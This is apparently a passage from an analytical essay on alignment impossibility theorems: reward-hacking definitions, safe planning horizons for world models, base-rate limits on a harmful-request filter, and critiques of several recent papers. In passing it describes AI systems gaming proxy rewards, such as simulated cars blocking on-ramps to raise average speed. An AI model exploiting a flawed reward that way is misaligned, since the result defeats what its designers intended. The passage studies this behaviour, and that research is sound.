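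Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce this result by writing that "model exploitation persists even in finite policy sets", but the counterexample doesn't show that. In it, the porter can plan with any world model, however bad, and no pair of models is exploitable. The counterexample shows only that an *interesting* unexploitable pair isn't guaranteed to exist, and here the guarantee fails for a harmless reason. They leave open which tasks and finite policy sets do have such pairs.

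Trying to carry the finite result over also revealed the missing condition in the 2022 theorem, which required only two policies with different visit counts. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, and A is truly better. A proxy must either rank A above B, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, rank B above A, which makes it hackable, or rank them equally, which makes it constant. The same thing happens with any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a single line, such as those of a robot that can only choose how many times to clean the attic. In that case, the first tie makes all the policies tie at once. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

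Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this a minor oversight that doesn't affect the paper's main ideas, and they are right for most sets of policies, but sets of two do come up. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a method that corrects a proxy by asking people to compare its results with those of a reference policy. They prove, assuming error-free comparisons among other things, that once the trained policy stops changing, the corrected proxy is unhackable relative to the set containing just that policy and the reference policy. For two policies, this means only that the proxy doesn't rank the truly worse one higher. This is useful, but it gives no assurance about the policies that further training might find.

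### A safe planning horizon

Two world models count as exploitable even if they differ only in how they rank two terrible policies, and only in the tenth decimal place. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also define a looser requirement. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the policies differ in value by more than ε under each model.

This requirement can be met if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error that the world model makes about the probability of any event in the next step. The world model and the true transition model are then not ε-exploitable, whatever the set of policies, if the effective planning horizon, in steps, is at most:

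*H* = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is ten steps. If the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than 1 percentage point and we tolerate a difference of one step's full reward, *H* is 11. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends *H* only to 101. The formula can't be improved in general, because for any longer horizon some pair of models with the same δ is ε-exploitable.

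The worst-case error δ is a demanding measure. If a model is confidently wrong about a single move, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon is little more than 1 + ε steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) repaired world models of simulated mazes by asking which of two imagined moves was more realistic. A program that knew the real maze answered in place of people. After 1,600 answers, the share of moves the model predicted correctly in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The researchers leave the connection to formal guarantees for future work, and much remains to be done because δ depends on the model's worst prediction.

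### The objection that unhackability is too strict

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" because only a rescaled version of the true reward meets it. This overlooks finite sets of policies, but it is fair for the sets that reinforcement learning usually searches.

Skalse and colleagues thought their definition might be too strict. It treats a proxy as hackable if some elaborate behaviour has a low proxy reward and a high true one, even if training would never reach that behaviour. For example, they point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. In earlier experiments by Pan and co-authors, training on flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

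Laidlaw and colleagues instead start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. They define hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter journey times. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck.

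This weaker requirement comes with a positive theorem. Let *r* be the correlation, and let *d* be how much a new policy improves the proxy reward, in standard deviations under the base policy. The true reward then improves by at least this many of its own standard deviations:

(*d* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

Here χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. It is 0 if they behave identically, and 1 if what the new policy does is, on average, twice as common under it as under the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

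Laidlaw and colleagues used this result to design a penalty for straying from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the base policy scored −2.28. A policy trained on average speed alone scored −57.38, and one trained with the penalty scored −1.15.

The theorem does not apply to any policy that does something the base policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this restriction is necessary. A correlation measured under the base policy puts no limit on the true reward where that policy never goes, so the worst reward function consistent with the correlation can be arbitrarily bad there. They train policies against the worst case in the region the base policy visits. This makes sense for traffic, where human driving is a reasonable starting point, but it offers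 little to designers who want an AI system to do something nobody has done before.

This does not conflict with the 2022 theorem, because unhackability covers every pair of policies, while the newer definition only compares one optimised policy with the base policy.

### What each pattern needs

The 2022 proof stopped working as soon as value was no longer linear in the thing being varied. Each of the four patterns behind most alignment theorems has ingredients of its own, and a proof can fail if any of them is missing:

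| Pattern | What the new problem must have | A case where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Items that can take one another, and themselves, as input; a map with no fixed point that the system can apply to its own answers | Answers that are probabilities, if only continuous maps are allowed |
| Underdetermination | A hidden factor that is free to vary and can cancel out any change in what we want to infer | A known planner, which rules out reversed goals |
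| Pivotal voter | Unrestricted ballots; independence between each pair of options and the rest | Preferences that follow a single line of options |
| Base rate | An identity that ties the measures together; groups that differ in one of its terms | Groups with equal base rates |

If the new problem lacks an ingredient the proof needs, the proof fails, but its conclusion may still hold, as with world models. Even when the ingredient is present, it has to play the same role in the new problem. Livson and Prokopenko found fixed points in both arithmetic and voting, but they couldn't use them to turn Gödel's proof into Arrow's.

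### A filter for harmful requests

Suppose a company offers a coding tool and a homework tool, and uses the same filter to refuse harmful requests to both. Harmful requests make up 10 per cent of requests to the coding tool and 2 per cent of those to the homework tool. The company wants the filter to treat both groups of users equally well.

The diagonal pattern does not prove impossibility here. If requests have a maximum length and their text determines whether they are harmful, a very large table could in principle list the right answer for each one, and a filter that used it would never be wrong.

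The base-rate pattern applies because each request is either harmful or harmless, the filter either refuses it or doesn't, and the two groups have different base rates. Chouldechova's identity for risk scores therefore holds for the filter, with a harmful request in place of a defendant who reoffends and a refusal in place of a high-risk label.

Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of harmful requests in both groups, and 80 per cent of its refusals are correct in both. For 10,000 requests to each tool, the results are:

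| | Coding tool | Homework tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful requests refused | 900 | 180 |
| Harmless requests refused | 225 | 45 |
| Share of harmless requests refused | 2.5% | 0.46% |

People with harmless requests are more than five times as likely to be refused if they use the coding tool. This follows from the arithmetic, so extra training cannot remove it while the other two measures stay equal and the filter remains imperfect.

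The company could equalise the refusal rates for harmless requests by giving up one of the other measures. It could let the filter wrongly refuse 2.5 per cent of harmless homework requests as well. The filter would then make 245 wrong homework refusals alongside the 180 correct ones, so only 42 per cent would be correct. Or the company could reduce wrong refusals to 0.46 per cent of harmless coding requests and keep 80 per cent of coding refusals correct. The filter would then catch only about 165 of the 1,000 harmful coding requests.

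## How to tell whether an impossibility theorem is trivial

An impossibility theorem can be correct and still be almost uninformative about alignment. A theorem is trivial if it holds for almost any property of the same form, or holds only because a definition is too loose or too strict. There is no standard test for triviality. This section combines five questions, most of which researchers have asked separately.

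### Does the proof also work for "prints 7"?

One test is to replace "aligned" or "safe" in the proof with an arbitrary property, such as "prints 7". If every step still works, the proof uses nothing about alignment, so it can't show that alignment is harder than printing 7.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it prints 7. Programmers still write programs that print 7 and can easily prove that they do. Undecidability alone is therefore no reason to think that safe programs are hard to write.

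In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao proves that if only one of *N* possible behaviours is safe, the safe fraction is 1/*N*. There are 2^(2^*m*) yes-or-no functions of *m* input bits, so a single safe function is 1 in 65,536 with four bits and 1 in 2^1024 with ten. But the function that tells whether a ten-bit number is even is just as rare, and a beginner can program it.

Arrow's theorem is less trivial because the impossibility depends on what independence requires. If we replace independence with an arbitrary requirement, such as printing the group's ranking in blue, the Borda count satisfies all the conditions.

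### Does it hold for realistic cases?

Theorems about all programs or all ballots may depend on cases that never arise in practice. CSER raised this objection to the claim that superintelligence cannot be contained, and the proofs for 123 software libraries support the objection.

In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measured how badly five voting rules fail those axioms on the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. To score independence, they removed one candidate at a time and checked how much the ranking of the others changed. A rule scores 1 if no removal changes anything and 0 if every removal reverses the remaining order.

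In the example with five people, the Borda scores put curry ahead of pizza by 7 points to 6, with sushi third. Removing sushi puts pizza ahead of curry, because three of the five prefer it, but removing curry or pizza doesn't change the order of the remaining two. Two of the three removals therefore preserve the order, which gives a score of 2/3. In the Scottish data, the Borda count consistently scored highest on both this measure and a measure of respect for majorities. Arrow's theorem implies that every voting rule fails in some cases, but it doesn't imply that all rules fail equally badly in practice.

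Yao has a good reply to this kind of test. A capable AI system with bad goals would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail, so we learn little from its behaviour on typical inputs. This is a reason to keep unusual inputs in the theorem's domain, but not unusual systems, because designers choose which system to build.

### Does it survive small errors?

A proof that perfection is impossible matters less if we can get very close. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proved that an algorithm can solve the halting problem for almost all programs on one common model of a computer. In this model, a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing 0s and 1s. The tape has a left end but no right end. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends, which doesn't count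 as halting.

A program in this model is a table that gives, for each of *n* internal states and each symbol, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If a random program has many states, it keeps entering new ones for a long time, so each move of the head is like a fresh coin toss. A head that starts at the left end and moves by coin tosses will fall off with probability 1, and in half of all programs it falls off at the first step. So as *n* grows, the share of programs for which running *n* steps settles the question approaches 100 per cent.

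This result has little bearing on programs that anyone cares about. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave open whether it holds for a tape that is infinite in both directions, and warn that "almost all" depends on how we count programs. For example, most possible texts in a programming language contain errors that stop them from running. If we counted those texts as programs that do nothing, almost every program would be trivial.

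Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, reached the opposite result for "optimal" programming languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. For these languages, every algorithm fails on a share of programs that stays above some positive level as the programs get longer. This is because the number of halting programs of up to *n* bits takes about *n* bits to describe. An algorithm with very few errors would estimate that number closely, so the estimate plus a short correction would describe it in fewer bits than it needs. Whether the share of failures can shrink to zero therefore depends on the language, and neither result is about the programs engineers write.

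In 2002 Gil Kalai proved a more robust, approximate version of Arrow's theorem. Suppose each voter picks one of the six rankings of three options at random. Kalai showed that a rule that meets independence and gives each option an even chance of ranking above any other can avoid cycles almost always only if it is close to a dictatorship. Arrow's original theorem guarantees only that at least one combination of ballots causes a problem such as a cycle, and with 100 voters a single combination has a probability of about 1 in 10^78.

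*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) extended this to every rule that meets independence, with any number of options. If cycles are rare enough, the rule nearly always gives the same result as one that never produces them. How rare the cycles must be doesn't depend on the number of voters. With three options, a rule that never produces cycles either copies or reverses one voter's ballot, or fixes at least part of the ranking in advance.

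The threshold does depend on how close a match we want. To guarantee a match except with probability ε, Mossel needed the chance of a cycle to be below exp(−*C*/ε²¹) for some constant *C*. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) improved this to a constant times ε³ for three options and showed that this is close to the best possible. If ε is 10 per cent and we set both constants to 1, Mossel's threshold is e^(−10²¹) and Keller's is one in a thousand. But Keller's actual constant is extremely small, and real voters don't choose at random, so the theorem gives no useful number for a real election. For comparison, majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings for three voters, or 5.6 per cent, and about 8.8 per cent of the time with very many random voters.

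An example adapted from *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) shows why the list has to include nearly fixed rankings. For each pair of options, the rule follows the voters if they all agree and otherwise follows a ranking chosen in advance. It satisfies unanimity and independence exactly and has no dictator. With 20 random voters and three options, it produces a cycle less than three times in a million, but the voters almost never change the result from the ranking chosen in advance.

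Some impossibility results are said to hold even when small errors are tolerated, but the tolerance is too small to allow any errors. *The Alignment Trap* states that verifying safety remains coNP-complete if we tolerate an error rate below the smallest possible nonzero rate. With 20 input bits, that smallest rate is about one in a million, so any lower tolerance allows no errors.

Even a very small error rate can be too high, though, if a single failure could be catastrophic. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with one error in a billion, fails every 11.6 days.

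### What does meet the requirements?

If only constant or identical objects meet a requirement, the definition may be too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues made this objection to unhackability.

A complete list of what satisfies the remaining requirements after we drop one can also be useful. Mossel gives such a list for Arrow's theorem without unanimity. Every rule on the list sorts the options into groups and ranks the groups in a fixed order, whatever the voters want. One voter determines the order within each group of three or more, but any method works within a group of two, including majority voting.

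Mossel considers all these rules undesirable, but one of them resembles what AI developers do. A model could always rank two ways of refusing to help build a weapon above helping, and let a majority choose between the refusals. This violates unanimity only if everyone prefers the help to one of the refusals.

Filmus's theorem also allows a sensible voting rule. Suppose a household votes separately on who does each of four chores, and each of its three members must get at least one. One way to guarantee this is to follow a single voter. The only other way is to assign some chores in advance so that everyone has one (for instance, Ann cooks, Ben cleans and Carol shops) and vote on the fourth.

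### Does it rule out things that exist?

If an argument implies that something can't exist, but it does exist, the argument contains a mistake or uses a word in an unusual sense. *The Alignment Trap* begins with what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that we would need examples covering every case to teach a model a safety rule, and that we could produce them only if we already knew the complete rule. Yao concludes that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible.

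The same argument would show that no model can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list the rules for that either. But models recognise cats they have never seen, so the examples don't have to cover every case. Yao could answer that safety, unlike cat recognition, has to be perfect. But then the claim is no longer a paradox, only the true statement that a model trained on incomplete examples may make mistakes.

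### Groups that disagree about the same cases

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single policy for a language model can satisfy groups with different moral views. In their model, each group judges every action in every context to be acceptable or unacceptable. A policy achieves "universal moral alignment" if it never takes an action that any group rejects. They make three assumptions:

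- Each group's judgements are consistent.
- In some context, two groups disagree about some action.
- Every action the policy takes is acceptable to at least one group.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions, because people who disagree about one action may still all accept another. For example, vegetarians and meat-eaters disagree about beef, but a caterer can serve everyone lentils.

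The conclusion does follow if we assume instead that, in some context, every available action is unacceptable to some group. But this assumption is almost the conclusion, and the proof is as short as the one about Ann, Ben and the joke. The abstract of *Mission Impossible* limits the claim to "non-degenerate" policies, which is meant to exclude a model that refuses to answer. The third assumption doesn't exclude such a model, because a refusal satisfies the assumption if at least one group accepts it.

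The repaired argument doesn't depend on morality, since it applies equally to one group that wants answers of under 50 words and another that wants more than 100. Its new assumption is probably true of some real moral questions. However, the argument does little to rule out nearly universal policies. If the groups have no acceptable action in common in 1 per cent of contexts, one policy can still satisfy all of them in the other 99 per cent. The definition itself isn't unreasonable, because ordinary policies meet its requirement wherever the groups do have an acceptable action in common.

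Habib and colleagues also argue that combining views can produce a policy that is misaligned with *every* group. In their example, each group accepts only its own favourite action and the policy picks among the favourites at random, so each group sometimes gets an action it rejects. They attribute the random choice to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but that theorem is about strategic voting and doesn't imply that the policy must choose at random. Every action pleases exactly one group, so always taking the same action would please just as many groups.

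In a milder version, groups rate actions from 0 to 1, and a policy satisfies a group if the group's average rating of its actions reaches a threshold. Suppose there are three actions, and each of three groups rates a different one 1 and the other two 0.2. Choosing at random gives each group an average of 0.47, which fails a threshold of 0.5. But the assumptions rule out compromises. If all three groups rate a fourth action 0.6, a policy that always takes it satisfies them all.

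The paper recommends asking people which actions they find acceptable, not only which of two they prefer. This practical advice is better than the theorem. If Ann prefers curry to pizza and Ben prefers pizza to curry, their comparisons conflict, but asking what each would accept might show that both are happy with pizza.

### Neural networks with failures everywhere

A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as neural networks of every size, that can come as close as we like to any continuous function. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) argues that any useful universal approximator has catastrophic failures almost everywhere. Yao concludes that interpretability research, automated safety verification, debate between AI systems, and constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) cannot succeed, because each relies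 on a universal approximator.

This argument does apply to a network that prints 7. In the most common kind of network, each neuron is on at one side of a boundary and off at the other. Yao counts every input near a boundary as catastrophic. For a network with 100 neurons and two inputs, this makes over 40 per cent of the input space catastrophic. But crossing a boundary can be harmless. A neuron that computes max(0, *x* − 20) switches on at 20, and at 20.01 its output is only 0.01. If we multiply the outputs of all 100 neurons by zero and add 7, the network prints 7 whatever the input, but the boundaries remain, so Yao's formula gives the same result.

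Yao also reasons from the family of networks to its members, arguing that any useful network must be unstable because the family can approximate wildly unstable functions. But polynomials are universal approximators too, and *x*² is well behaved. Engineers deploy a particular network, so only that network's stability matters.

Yao cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney to show that nearly all smooth functions have catastrophic points everywhere, but the theorem supports the opposite conclusion. Whitney proved that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has folds only along curves and cusps only at isolated points, so most points are neither folds nor cusps.

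Yao's formula for large networks also gives the wrong numbers. In the formula, the catastrophic share of inputs approaches 100 per cent as the change to the input shrinks. It should approach zero, because fewer inputs lie within a smaller distance of a boundary. For example, if a single layer has 100 neurons and two inputs that range over a disc of radius 1, the boundaries are 100 straight lines. The points within 0.001 of them cover at most 13 per cent of the disc, but the formula gives practically 100 per cent.

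Yao calculates from this formula that the largest safe network has about 0.000028 parameters. No network is that small, so none meets the requirement. Because this definition of safety excludes even the network that always prints 7, it doesn't measure safety.

Yao asks why neural networks are so useful if they fail everywhere, and answers that the failures are latent, so ordinary data rarely trigger them but an adversary can find them. Experiments have shown that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough that a network misclassifies them. This vulnerability doesn't follow from Yao's proof. Yao's conclusion about verification also conflicts with Agarwal's experiment, where a sound method certified a small network on almost half of a square of inputs.

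### In defence of general theorems

An impossibility theorem about safety can save a lot of effort even if its proof would work equally well for the property "prints 7". Rice's theorem, for example, lets us reject any claim to have a perfect detector of unsafe programs without examining the detector.

General theorems also show which assumptions we need to add. The no-free-lunch theorem does this for safety tests, and the theorem about causal abstraction does it for interpretability.

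*The Deterministic Horizon* sets a higher standard for calling an impossibility result a design specification. Designers must be able to calculate the limit from known features of the system, know from the result how much performance suffers beyond it, and have a practical rule for what to do instead.

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is a model for a nontrivial impossibility theorem. If a line flips 11 per cent of the bits sent through it, its capacity is about half a bit of message for each bit sent. Suitable codes can make errors as rare as we like at any rate below that capacity, but some errors are unavoidable above it.

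One example in the thesis is an AI system that first searches for documents and then writes an answer. If the system answers half of all questions correctly, either the search or the writing might be failing half the time, and a single score can't show which. The thesis therefore recommends at least as many independent measures as the system has stages. Engineers can use this underdetermination argument to determine exactly which data to collect.

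The thesis lists Arrow's and Rice's theorems among its precedents, but neither shows how much we lose by going beyond the limit. The approximate versions of Arrow's theorem and the scores from Scottish elections come closer to measuring this loss. Chouldechova's identity meets this standard best among the alignment results, because a designer can enter the base rates and calculate how far the error rates must differ.

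The four proof patterns fare differently on the five questions:

| | Diagonal (Rice) | Underdetermination (inferring preferences) | Pivotal voter (Arrow) | Base rate (risk scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proof work for an arbitrary property? | Yes, for any property of what programs compute that some have and others lack | For anything that an unknown factor can cancel out | No, it uses the specific requirements | For any predicted outcome, but only for certain fairness measures |
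| Does it hold for realistic cases? | Often not, because engineers can choose programs they can verify | Yes, unless we make assumptions about how people choose | Only if preferences are varied enough | Yes, whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect |
| Does it survive small errors? | Depends on how we count programs | Yes, the possible error is large | Yes, for voters who choose at random | Yes, but a larger tolerance can remove the conflict |
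| What escapes it? | Checkers that sometimes reject safe programs | Methods that assume something about the planner | Dictators, or rules that give up another requirement | Perfect prediction or equal base rates |
| What would an exaggerated version rule out? | Software that engineers have already proved safe | People understanding each other's preferences | Voting rules that work well enough in practice | Scores with small, tolerable differences between groups |
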